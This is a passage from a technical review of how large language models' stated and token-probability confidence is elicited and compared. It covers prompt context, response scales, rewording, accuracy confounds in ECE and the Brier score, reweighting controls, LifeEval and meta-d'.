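where $s$ is the underlying confidence, $\lambda_m$ is the model's slope, $\alpha_m$ is its starting point and $\varepsilon$ is noise. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) uses a formula of this kind for the two arms of an experiment, and compares unequal slopes to measuring one arm in miles and the other in kilometres.

| Level | Condition | What it would license for models A and B |
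|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Both scores reflect the same underlying state | No numerical comparison yet |
| Same units (metric) | $\lambda_A = \lambda_B$ | "A's confidence falls more than B's from easy to hard questions" |
| Same zero point (scalar) | Also $\alpha_A = \alpha_B$ | "A is surer of this claim than B", averaged over the noise |
| Same noise (strict) | Also the same distribution of $\varepsilon$ | Treating a single response from A like one from B |

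Suppose A gives a confidence score of $0.2 + 0.8s$ and B gives $0.6 + 0.4s$, where $s$ is the state each is in. When both are in state 0.5, A gives 0.6 and B gives 0.8, so B looks surer. Now suppose B gives $0.1 + 0.8s$ instead. The scores now have the same units, so a rise in $s$ from 0.25 to 0.75 adds 0.4 to either one, but A's score is still 0.1 higher than B's whenever they are in the same state.

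Researchers don't fully agree on which comparisons each level allows. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats*, a study of a tobacco-dependence questionnaire, treats equal units as enough for comparing ratings between groups. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators* also requires equal starting points before comparing group averages. The second example supports the stricter rule, since A's extra 0.1 remained despite equal units. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, scores can't be compared across groups at all if the structure differs. The structure would differ if A's number followed how likely its answer was to be right while B's followed how familiar the wording looked.

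Nobody can observe $s$ directly, so psychologists ask several questions about the same trait and look for any that work differently in one group. A tester could do the same with models by asking for confidence in several wordings and treating each wording as a separate question. If one wording raised B's scores but not A's, it would stand out from the rest. But if B added 0.1 under every wording, the tester couldn't tell this apart from B really being surer.

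*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) addresses this kind of across-the-board bias in personality tests, where agreeing with a statement can count for or against a trait. A habit of agreeing raises the average agreement with both kinds of statement, while the trait pushes the two averages apart. Half the difference between the averages therefore estimates the trait, and half their sum estimates the habit. The paper concludes that the models' apparent profiles are largely response bias.

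The same calculation would work for confidence. A tester asks for the probability that an answer is right and, in a separate conversation, the probability that it is wrong. If the model gives 0.9 and 0.3, the two add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Assuming the model inflates both numbers equally, each is 0.1 too high, and the corrected confidence is 0.8. This would detect a tendency to give high numbers, but it would miss errors when the two numbers add up to 1, such as a mistaken 0.9 for "right" and 0.1 for "wrong".

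Measurement invariance also presupposes that both groups have the trait. *Position* (2025) therefore argues that nobody should interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's until someone has tested for invariance. For two models' confidence, a functionalist like Elliott could say that the shared trait is a state that plays the same role in both models' choices. Without some such state, "same underlying confidence" has no meaning, and we can compare only the models' records of right and wrong answers.

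### One answer in three contexts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang measured how much the way of asking alone changes a model's confidence score. They tested five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets (trivia, school science, common misconceptions and academic subjects), giving 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model gave a short answer and a stated probability in the same response. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability.

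The first context was the bare question followed by "Answer:". The second moved "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply. The third was the original prompt, which asked for an answer and a probability. The model had written its answer in response to this prompt.

| Score, averaged over 20 settings | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
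| Token probability, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Context has a large effect on ECE in individual settings, even though average ECE is nearly the same under the two contexts (0.309 and 0.308). With the bare question, the average absolute gap in ECE between stated confidence and token probability is 0.304. Switching to the original prompt shifts this gap by 0.287 on average, up in some settings and down in others. In 8 of the 20 settings, the switch reverses which score is better calibrated, with 95% intervals that exclude a tie in both contexts.

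The shifts go both ways because the context changes the mean token score so much, from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. The low scores are usually below the model's accuracy and the high ones are always above it, so which context gives the smaller error depends on how accurate the model is.

The context also changes how the token score ranks right answers against wrong ones. For example, a right answer might get 0.10 and a wrong one 0.15 after the bare question, then 0.85 and 0.70 after the original prompt. The token score's AUROC, which depends only on this ranking, rises in all 20 settings, from 0.568 to 0.757 on average. A tester can't undo this change by rescaling the scores, because rescaling keeps them in the same order. On average, stated confidence has an AUROC 0.134 higher than the token score's after the bare question, but 0.055 lower after the original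 prompt.

The confidence scores carry different information in the two contexts, even after recalibration. When Kim and Kang fitted a separate isotonic map in each context, the Brier score was still 0.196 for the bare question and 0.170 for the original prompt. Applying the map from one context to the other worsened the Brier score by 0.124 or 0.149, depending on the direction. So a threshold that works under one prompt may be badly wrong under another, even for the same model and answers.

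Telling the model to give only a short guess improves the ranking most. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, that instruction alone raises the token score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. This may be because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so the probability of a one-word answer reflects style as much as correctness, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Deleting the request for a probability from the original prompt leaves the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.759.

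The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in the base versions of the five models, where the AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

These results may explain some of the disagreement over whether stated confidence or token probability is better. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published studies that compare stated confidence with a probability-based score. The studies use fifteen methods in total. As far as Kim and Kang could reconstruct, nine of the methods get the probability-based score using a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence, and six using a prompt that does. The review covers only a small selection of papers, so it can't show how common either practice is.

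### The response scale

Stated confidence also depends on the range of numbers allowed. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number on various scales, using questions on academic knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its responses. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

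The most common confidence score differed between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68.4% of questions, GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often, and two Llama 4 models wrote 90 most often. Gemini's and GPT-5.2's most common scores were also too high. Gemini was right on 79% of the questions where it wrote 100, a lower success rate than GPT-5.2's 85% on the questions where it wrote 95.

Dai and Wang varied how finely the confidence scale was divided and where it began and ended, to test whether the scale itself matters. Their main measure, metacognitive efficiency, is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it does the task. A value of 1 means that confidence captures all the available information.

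| Model | 0 to 100 | 0 to 20 | 60 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Every model did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. The gains were statistically significant and ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.07 for the two Llama models. (A seventh, smaller model gained 0.08.) Scales coarser than 0 to 20 did worse, and 0 to 5 was the worst of these for every model. Dai and Wang recommend 0 to 20, which seems reasonable for improving a given model's results. The change hardly affects the comparison between models, since all six keep the same ranking.

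Raising the lower limit to 60 moves Qwen3-235B from third place to fifth, behind Llama 4 Scout and Gemini. This reordering could partly be noise, because the middle models are close together and the published tests cover each model's fall in efficiency, not the changes in rank.

The models' habits explain why a shared scale can treat them unequally. Dai and Wang convert each response $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ into

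$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - l}{u - l}.$$

On the scale from 60 to 100, a 90 becomes $30/40 = 0.75$, a 95 becomes 0.875 and a 100 stays at 1. If each model kept giving its most common number, the change of scale would lower the Llama models' confidence by 0.15 and GPT-5.2's by 0.075, while Gemini's would not change. The models come close to this. Their responses cluster near the top of the new range, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's responses cover only 3.1% of it, just over one point.

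Even when the prompt asked for a number from 3 to 38, more than half of each model's responses were still multiples of five. Qwen3-30B gave numbers clearly outside the range 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 8.6% of the time, so the two models didn't follow the instruction equally well. Lowering the top of the usual scale from 100 to 97 reduced every model's efficiency by about 0.02, which suggests that the number 100 itself affects the responses.

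Some testers let the model choose a phrase such as "highly likely" and then convert the phrase to a number themselves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* spaces its verbal categories equally between 0 and 1. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, take the numbers from research on how people perceive such phrases, so "almost certain" becomes 0.95. A model that would have written 1.0 is therefore recorded as 0.95 when it chooses that phrase.

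### Rephrased prompts and equivalent answers

Smaller changes in wording often have little effect on the confidence score. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models. They used ten rewordings of the instruction to answer the question and measured how much the confidence score varied when the meaning of the model's answer stayed the same. For stated confidence, the standard deviation across wordings averaged about 0.014.

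Rewording the request for confidence had a larger effect, raising the average standard deviation to about 0.087. The seven versions used different numerical ranges, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or offered a list of phrases. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent than larger ones, which matters when a leaderboard includes both.

Averages like these can hide extreme cases. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters answered a trivia question about titanium correctly under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five.

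Other checks have found stated confidence fairly steady across wordings. *I-CALM* (2026) asked GPT-4o mini obscure factual questions under four paraphrased prompts and found overlapping 95% intervals for the Brier score and only slight changes in ECE. *Look It Up* (2025) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet two versions of the confidence request on 100 queries, and the scores under the two versions correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. However, the correlation would have been 1 even if the second version had lowered every score by 0.2. The result therefore supports the claim that both wordings measure much the same thing in each model, but it doesn't show whether 0.8 under one wording equals 0.8 under the other.

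Rewording a request for confidence without changing its meaning can also change which parts of a model most affect the score, though the evidence is limited. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the ten internal components that contribute most to stated confidence in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Under three rewordings of the request, between six and eight of the top ten components were the same as under the original.

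Confidence scores that stay the same when the prompt is reworded aren't necessarily good, because a model that wrote 0.9 for everything would also be perfectly robust to rewording. Xia and colleagues therefore add two tests that vary the answer and keep the prompt fixed. Equivalent answers should get about the same confidence, and answers that differ in meaning should get different confidence. Stated confidence did very well on the first test and poorly on the second. Depending on the question set, the scores of answers with different meanings were only 0.03 to 0.08 further apart than those of equivalent answers.

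ECE and AUROC may not reveal when a confidence score doesn't depend on the answer. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built an estimator that based its scores only on each question's true difficulty. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but it gave "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score as answers to the same question.

Kim and Kang found something similar when they supplied answers for models to rate. The models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The wrong answers averaged 0.76, so the scores for two incompatible answers often added up to far more than 1, the maximum if the scores were probabilities.

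But the two papers seem to disagree about equivalent answers. Xia and colleagues report almost no variation, while Kim and Kang found that on trivia questions, confidence was 0.114 higher for a dataset's main spelling of a correct answer than for an accepted alternative. The results probably differ because the answers came from different sources. Xia and colleagues compared answers that the model itself had produced. Kim and Kang used alternative spellings that the model mostly wouldn't write itself. These matched its own correct answers in 18% of cases, compared with 77% for the main spelling.

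This complicates the use of shared-claim probabilities. When two models score a pool of each other's answers, each scores some claims written in its own style and others written in the other model's style, and it may give the latter lower probabilities because of their wording. The size of the effect also varied between models, from 0.030 for Llama 3 8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5 9B. A tester can reduce the problem by rewriting all the answers in one neutral form before either model scores them, but a form that seems neutral may still be closer to one model's style than to the other's.

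### What a shared protocol secures

An elicitation protocol is the full set of choices behind a score, including the prompt, the response scale and the way the score is read out. Using one protocol for all models stops a tester from comparing a stated number with a token probability, or a score on a 0 to 20 scale with one on a 60 to 100 scale. If the tester also fixes the claims and the grading, any remaining difference must come from the models or from how they react to the protocol.

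Changing the prompt can affect one model's calibration much more than another's. When Kim and Kang had the models choose among lettered options in the science questions, moving from the bare context to the original prompt changed the ECE of token probability by 0.343 for Qwen3.5 9B and by 0.002 for Llama 3 8B. As a hypothetical example, suppose Llama's ECE is about 0.10 in both contexts, while Qwen's is 0.05 in one and 0.393 in the other. If one tester used the first context for both models and another used the second, they would disagree about which model is better calibrated.

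In terms of measurement invariance, a shared protocol gives both models the same questionnaire but doesn't make their slopes or starting points equal. Picking the most natural prompt wouldn't help either, because models are trained on different prompts. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is a neutral baseline for token probability.

### Comparing systems instead of models

People always use a model through some prompt, so a tester could treat the model and its protocol as one system and compare systems, rather than try to measure the model's confidence apart from any prompt. The protocols would not have to match. Model A could use a 0 to 20 scale and model B a list of phrases, as long as both systems are calibrated.

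This is a good reply for anyone choosing which system to install, and it requires only calibration as the common scale. Kim and Kang likewise advise measuring token probability with the prompt that will be used in practice. Xia and colleagues accept that ordinary calibration measures are enough when prompts are fixed and answers vary little.

When models A and B use different prompts, the comparison tests each model together with its prompt. Even if A is better calibrated, we learn little about how it would do with another prompt, as the failure of the recalibration maps to carry over shows. A company that rewrites its prompt has a new system and needs to test it again. If A's developer tried fifty prompts and B's developer tried one, A's lead may come from the extra attempts. A fair comparison would give both developers the same number of attempts, on questions that don't appear in the final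 test.

Treating the prompt as part of the system works less well for comparing how confident two agents are. Suppose a prompt that urges caution lowers agent A's stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, but A still answers and abstains at the same penalties as before. On Elliott's account, A is as confident as it was, and only its reporting has changed. Treating the prompt as part of the system would count the drop as a loss of confidence.

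A tester who wants to make a claim about the models themselves can repeat the comparison under many protocols. If one model has the lower calibration error under every reasonable wording and scale, the choice of prompt doesn't explain its lead. If the ranking changes with the wording, the tester can say which model is better calibrated only under a specified protocol.

Larger differences generally need less of this checking. The second- and third-placed models on the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard have calibration errors of 20 and 51. In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, rewording the request typically moved a stated score by about 9 points. Those experiments used other models and easier questions, and the 9 points is a change in individual scores, not in calibration error. Still, wording alone seems unlikely to explain the 31-point gap between the two leaderboard models, though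 it could easily explain a gap of three points.

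## Calibration error when models differ in accuracy

A difference in accuracy alone can change two models' calibration scores, even when they answer the same questions under the same prompt. Suppose models A and B both report a confidence of 1.0 for every answer, but A is right 90% of the time and B is right 60% of the time. Each model's answers all fall in one bin, so A has an ECE of $1.0 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and B has an ECE of $1.0 - 0.6 = 0.4$.

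One can say that A is better calibrated, because its confidence of 1.0 is closer to its accuracy than B's is. Someone who trusts both models' stated confidence will be misled by one in ten of A's answers and four in ten of B's.

Another interpretation is that the models treat confidence the same way, since both always report 1.0, and differ only in accuracy. If B learned enough facts to get 90% right and still reported 1.0 every time, its ECE would fall to 0.1, even though it would be no better at recognising its own mistakes.

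Both descriptions are correct. ECE measures how far off a model's confidence numbers are if a user takes them at face value, and A is better for that purpose. A researcher can't use ECE to determine which model is the better judge of its own answers, and in this example the two models judge their answers equally well.

### How accuracy enters the score

Yang and colleagues work out the effect for models whose confidence does vary. They assume that two models have the same distribution of confidence on their right answers, with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and the same distribution on their wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Only the accuracy $a$ differs. A right answer then adds $(1-\mu_1)^2 + \sigma_1^2$ to the Brier score on average, and a wrong answer adds $\mu_0^2 + \sigma_0^2$, so

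$$\text{BS}(a) = a\left[(1-\mu_1)^2 + \sigma_1^2\right] + (1-a)\left[\mu_0^2 + \sigma_0^2\right].$$

This is linear in $a$, and it decreases as $a$ increases whenever right answers are penalized less than wrong ones. This is normally the case because models tend to give high confidence to both.

ECE involves absolute values, so it has no such simple formula in general. But if confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the gaps all have the same sign and ECE is just mean confidence minus accuracy, which works out as

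$$\text{ECE}(a) = (1-a)\,\mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1).$$

Suppose two models each assign a confidence of 0.95 to 80% of their right answers and 50% of their wrong ones, and 0.85 to the rest. Their mean confidence is then $\mu_1 = 0.93$ on right answers and $\mu_0 = 0.90$ on wrong ones.

| | Accuracy 60% | Accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.329 | 0.087 |
| ECE | 0.318 | 0.027 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.65 |

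The more accurate model looks almost perfectly calibrated, while the other looks badly overconfident. AUROC is the same for both because it depends only on how confidence is distributed among right answers and among wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues offer this as a limiting case, not a description of real models. To see what happens in practice, they compared eight pairs of open models on five question sets. Some pairs were a small and a large model from one family, such as Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Others were the same model with more and less reasoning before it answers. Across the 40 comparisons, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE correlated at −0.670 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45), so a larger lead in accuracy tended to come with a larger lead in calibration.

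The correlation could arise because higher accuracy automatically lowers ECE, or because stronger models are better judges of their own answers. Several of the 40 comparisons also share a model, so they are less informative than 40 independent ones. Factors other than accuracy also affect ECE. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini, its ECE on the trained question sets fell greatly, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

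### Three controls for accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose three ways to compare two models at equal accuracy.

The same-outcome control keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two models have identical accuracy on those questions. Across the 40 comparisons, it kept between 55% and 93% of the questions, with a median of 78%.

The reweighting control keeps every question but changes how much each answer counts. If the stronger model has accuracy $a_A$ and the weaker one $a_B$, each of the stronger model's answers gets the weight

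$$w = \begin{cases} a_B/a_A & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

For the two models that always report a confidence of 1.0, A's right answers get a weight of $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$ and its wrong ones a weight of $0.4/0.1 = 4$. This lowers A's weighted accuracy to 60% and raises its ECE to 0.4, the same as B's.

In the shared-candidate control, both models assign probabilities to the same pool of answers, as in the Canberra and Sydney example. The share of true claims is therefore the same for both models.

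The controls can give conflicting results. Here are the results for the two Qwen2.5 models' stated confidence on trivia questions. The small model answered 41.4% of the questions correctly, and the large one 71.7%.

| Comparison | ECE, 7 billion | ECE, 72 billion | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.328 | 0.206 | Large model |
| Same outcomes | 0.270 | 0.276 | Small model, barely |
| Reweighted outcomes | 0.328 | 0.400 | Small model |
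| Shared candidates | 0.284 | 0.186 | Large model |

Reweighting turns the large model's 12-point lead into a 7-point deficit because the model was highly confident in its wrong answers. Its Brier score rose from 0.205 to 0.387 after reweighting, which implies that its confidence in a typical wrong answer was about 0.8.

Yang and colleagues call such a change of winner a ranking reversal. This table shows how often each control reversed the ECE ranking, out of 40 comparisons for each confidence measure.

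| Confidence score | Same outcomes only | Reweighting only | Shared candidates only | Two or three controls | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 55.0% | 27.5% |
| P(True) | 2.5% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| Agreement across runs | 10.0% | 2.5% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 27.5% |

At least one of the three controls changed the winner in about 72% of cases, but three controls give three chances of a reversal. If each control's winner were decided by a coin toss, at least one would disagree with the original ranking 87.5% of the time. Counting each control separately and including the Brier score, 265 of 720 comparisons (37%) reversed. Sampling error accounts for some of these reversals. Under a stricter test that required clear differences in both directions, the share of cases with an ECE reversal fell from 72% to 26%.

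Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracy differed by less than 10 points, as we would expect if differences in accuracy cause them. They were common above 10 points, but didn't become steadily more common as the gap grew. Reversals also occurred when answers could earn partial credit. On programming problems graded by the share of tests passed, the large Qwen2.5 model's ECE was 8.0 points lower than the small model's before reweighting and 8.5 points higher afterward.

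### Selecting on the outcome

The same-outcome and reweighting controls select or weight answers by their correctness label. But that label is what the confidence score is supposed to predict, and forecasters have long known that selecting cases by their outcome is risky.

Suppose a newspaper reviews weather forecasts only after storms. A forecaster who correctly gave each storm a 30% chance will seem to have missed them all. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that under this practice even the most skilful forecasts can look bad if the events are hard to predict. It concludes that cases can safely be grouped by forecast, but not by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that simply separating cases by whether the event occurred is enough to bias the evaluation.

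A small example shows that reweighting has this problem. Model A gives a confidence of 0.9 to half its answers and 0.7 to the other half, and is perfectly calibrated. Of 100 answers, 45 are right and 5 wrong at 0.9, and 35 are right and 15 wrong at 0.7, so its accuracy is 80%. To compare it with a model whose accuracy is 50%, we weight each of A's right answers by $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each wrong one by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$.

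| A's score | Weighted right | Weighted wrong | Weighted accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28.1 | 12.5 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 21.9 | 37.5 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The weighted ECE is

$$0.406 \times 0.208 + 0.594 \times 0.332 \approx 0.28.$$

Before reweighting, A's ECE was 0. Suppose B, the model with 50% accuracy, gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. B is overconfident by 20 points, so its ECE is 0.20. After reweighting, B has a lower ECE than A, even though A's original confidence values were exactly right. The Brier score ranking also reverses, because A's score rises from 0.15 to 0.31 while B's stays at 0.29.

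Reweighting also spoils the Brier score's incentive to be honest. If an agent believes that an answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the tester gives right answers weight $w_1$ and wrong ones weight $w_0$, the report with the best expected score is

$$q = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0(1-p)}.$$

With the weights above, A would get its best result by reporting 0.69 when its actual confidence is 0.9, and 0.37 when it is 0.7. A developer who knew that testers would compare a strong model with a weaker one this way could improve the strong model's result by making it understate its confidence.

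Yang and colleagues state the assumption that would make the weights valid, which they call conditional exchangeability. Among right answers, the distribution of confidence must be comparable at both levels of accuracy, and likewise among wrong answers. A gives 0.9 to 45 of its 80 right answers and to 5 of its 20 wrong ones, so the assumption is that it would keep those shares, 56% and 25%, on questions hard enough to cut its accuracy to 50%. By Bayes's rule, the odds that an answer with score $c$ is right are

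$$\frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{\Pr(c \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(c \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

For A's score of 0.9, the second fraction is $0.5625/0.25 = 2.25$. At 80% accuracy, the odds that the answer is right are $4 \times 2.25 = 9$, which matches a confidence of 0.9. At 50% accuracy, the odds are 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. So if a model's confidence in its right and wrong answers stays fixed while its accuracy changes, the model can't be calibrated at both accuracies unless it uses only scores of 0 and 1. The assumption of fixed confidence fails for a model that lowers its confidence on harder questions, as a calibrated model should.

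Yang and colleagues justify the weights by analogy to a drug study, and the analogy has a related weakness. In a drug study, a confounder such as age may affect both which drug patients take and how well they recover. Yang and colleagues treat the choice of model as the drug and correctness as the confounder. But correctness doesn't affect which model the tester picks. It depends on the model and in turn affects the calibration score. They come close to saying this when they suggest that some of the calibration gains from extra reasoning are "mediated by improved answer accuracy". One may want to measure only the gains that don't come from accuracy, but this requires assuming how confident the model would have been at a different accuracy.

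They advise reading the three controls together, with reweighting as the default, the same-outcome comparison as a check on it, and shared candidates as a diagnostic. They regard the conclusion as stable if the controls agree.

Agreement between the first two controls is weaker evidence than it appears, because both select on the outcome. In the experiments, they agreed in 79% of cases on whether a ranking reversed, but they can also both be wrong. In the earlier example of the calibrated model A and the overconfident model B, suppose that B is right only on questions that A also gets right, and that A's confidence in its right answers doesn't depend on whether B was right too. The models then share an outcome on 70 of 100 questions, 50 that both got right and 20 that both got wrong. Accuracy on those 70 is 71%, so B's constant confidence of 0.7 now has an ECE of only 0.01, while A's ECE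 has risen to 0.08. Both controls therefore rank B ahead of A, even though A is perfectly calibrated on the full set of questions.

These controls still show that a calibration lead may depend on accuracy. In the trivia example, the large Qwen2.5 model led partly because it made fewer mistakes to be overconfident about. But a reversal under these controls doesn't establish that the less accurate model is better calibrated.

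### Scoring the same answers

The shared-candidate control avoids this problem by giving both models the same pool of answers, which holds accuracy fixed, and by counting every answer equally, whether it is right or wrong. If a model's probabilities for those answers are calibrated, its ECE is 0, regardless of how good it is at producing answers.

Using a shared pool of candidate answers changes what the test measures. A model that is calibrated about its own answers may judge another model's answers poorly, and Yang and colleagues say that the shared pool should not replace a test of own-answer confidence. Agreement across runs was the score most often affected by the shared pool alone, which was the only control to reverse 35% of its rankings. Open-ended factual questions were affected more than multiple-choice ones. The shared pool was the only control to reverse the ranking in 46% of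 cases on one set of questions about current facts, compared with 4% on a multiple-choice set of academic problems.

A shared pool can also reveal self-preference, where a model gives its own answer more confidence than a competing answer that has better support. Suppose A's answers are right 80% of the time and B's 50% of the time, and each model gives the rival's answers the correct probability but adds 0.1 to its own. A then gives 0.9 to its own answers and 0.5 to B's, while B gives 0.8 to A's answers and 0.6 to its own. If the answers never coincide, each model has an error of 0.1 on half the pool, so both have an ECE of 0.05 despite their difference in accuracy. Calculating the error separately for each model's answers shows that all of it comes from the answers the model wrote itself.

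*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* includes a similar test, although none of the tested models wrote the answers. Eleven models received the same 1,790 prewritten answers to factual questions, of which 52.12% were correct, and estimated the probability that each was right. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own earlier response. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 95.7% and an ECE of 0.45, while OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 53.8% and an ECE of 0.02. The other nine models had ECEs between 0.08 and 0.37. Accuracy cannot explain these differences because it was the same for every model. As with forecaster F, though, an ECE near 0 doesn't show that o3 could tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

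### Hard and easy questions

Even for a single model, calibration error depends on how hard the questions are. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that difficulty changes accuracy more than confidence.

Suppose a model's average confidence is always $0.35 + 0.5a$, where $a$ is its accuracy on the questions. At 50% accuracy, its confidence is 60%, so it is overconfident by 10 points. At 70% accuracy, the two match, and at 90%, its confidence is 80%, so it is underconfident by 10 points. Two models that both follow this rule can have very different calibration errors on the same benchmark just because one is less accurate on it.

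The study of eleven models tested for the effect with a new set of questions called LifeEval. The researchers preregistered the study, which means they published a plan for their main analyses before carrying it out. LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states how confident it is that this is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a man who has reached 25, a model might predict 78 with a margin of 5 years. The researchers then use US government life tables to add up the probabilities of his dying at each age from 73 to 83. This gives the true probability that the prediction is within the margin, so they don't have to estimate it from a handful of right and wrong answers.

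A narrower margin makes the question harder without changing its subject. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their predictions had a 9.6% chance of falling within the margin. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the chance was 92.0%. The same models were overconfident by about 25 percentage points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest.

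LifeEval also allows models to be compared without reweighting, because their accuracy on it was nearly equal. The best possible predictions would have had a 56.8% chance of success on average, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%. Yet their calibration differed widely, with ECE ranging from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3, both among those ten.

The models differed most in how much their confidence responded to difficulty. The researchers measured the slope at which overconfidence rose as questions got harder. A slope of 1 means roughly that a model's confidence did not change with difficulty, so every point of lost accuracy became a point of overconfidence. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.092 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.053. Models trained for reasoning did much better than the others, with an average correlation of 0.94 between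 stated confidence and the true probability, against 0.48 for the rest.

Some of that advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. A Claude model acting as judge found strong signs of drawing on specific table values in about 71% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and in none from Claude Haiku 3. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers removed all responses with any sign of this, but that left only 35 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45 from DeepSeek-R1.

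On most benchmarks, researchers can't set the difficulty this way, and it differs from model to model. The study also used logic questions from a law-school admission test, and kept the 86 for which every model gave a usable response. Claude Haiku 3 got 29% of them right, with an ECE of 0.42, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% right, with an ECE of 0.01. These figures describe how well users could rely on each model's confidence on such questions, but not how well calibrated Gemini would be on logic questions that were as hard for it as these were for Haiku.

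Higher accuracy doesn't always lower expected calibration error (ECE). On a reading test, o3 got 97.7% of the questions right with an average confidence of 75.6%, and its ECE was 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B got 83.8% right with an average confidence of 85.5%, and its ECE was 0.12. The formula in which ECE falls steadily as accuracy rises applies to overconfident models. When an underconfident model gets more questions right at the same confidence, its ECE rises.

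LifeEval suggests a better way to control for skill than sorting answers by outcome. A tester can vary difficulty using something known before the model answers, such as the margin of error or the number of steps in a problem, and compare the models' calibration errors at levels where their accuracy is similar. Dawid's test sets allow this kind of selection. A model that is calibrated at every level of difficulty will have an ECE of 0 at any level the tester picks, whereas reweighting can give it an error of 0.28. The two models may then be answering different questions, so the tester also has to check that the levels differ in difficulty and not in subject.

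### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers face the same problem, and their main solution comes from signal detection theory. It starts with a task that has two kinds of item, such as true and false statements. Let $H$ be the share of true statements that an agent calls true and $F$ the share of false statements that it calls true. Its skill at the task is

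$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, $d'$ is about $1 - (-1) = 2$.

The theory explains these figures by assuming that each statement gives the agent some amount of evidence. This amount follows one normal distribution for true statements and another for false ones, and $d'$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The agent calls a statement true if the evidence is above some cut-off. An agent that judges its own answers ideally is more confident the further the evidence is from the cut-off.

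Even ideal judges differ in AUROC if they differ in skill. With $d' = 1$ and no bias towards either answer, an ideal judge is right 69% of the time and its confidence has an AUROC of about 0.66. With $d' = 2$, it is right 84% of the time and its AUROC is about 0.80. Neither wastes any evidence, but better evidence makes right answers surer and leaves the mistakes closer to the cut-off. As *The future of metacognition research* puts it, AUROC is independent of any general tendency to be confident but remains sensitive to performance on the task. (AUROC stayed at 0.65 in the example of the two models with 60% and 90% accuracy only because both had the same confidence distributions for right and wrong answers, and ideal judges with different skill do not.)

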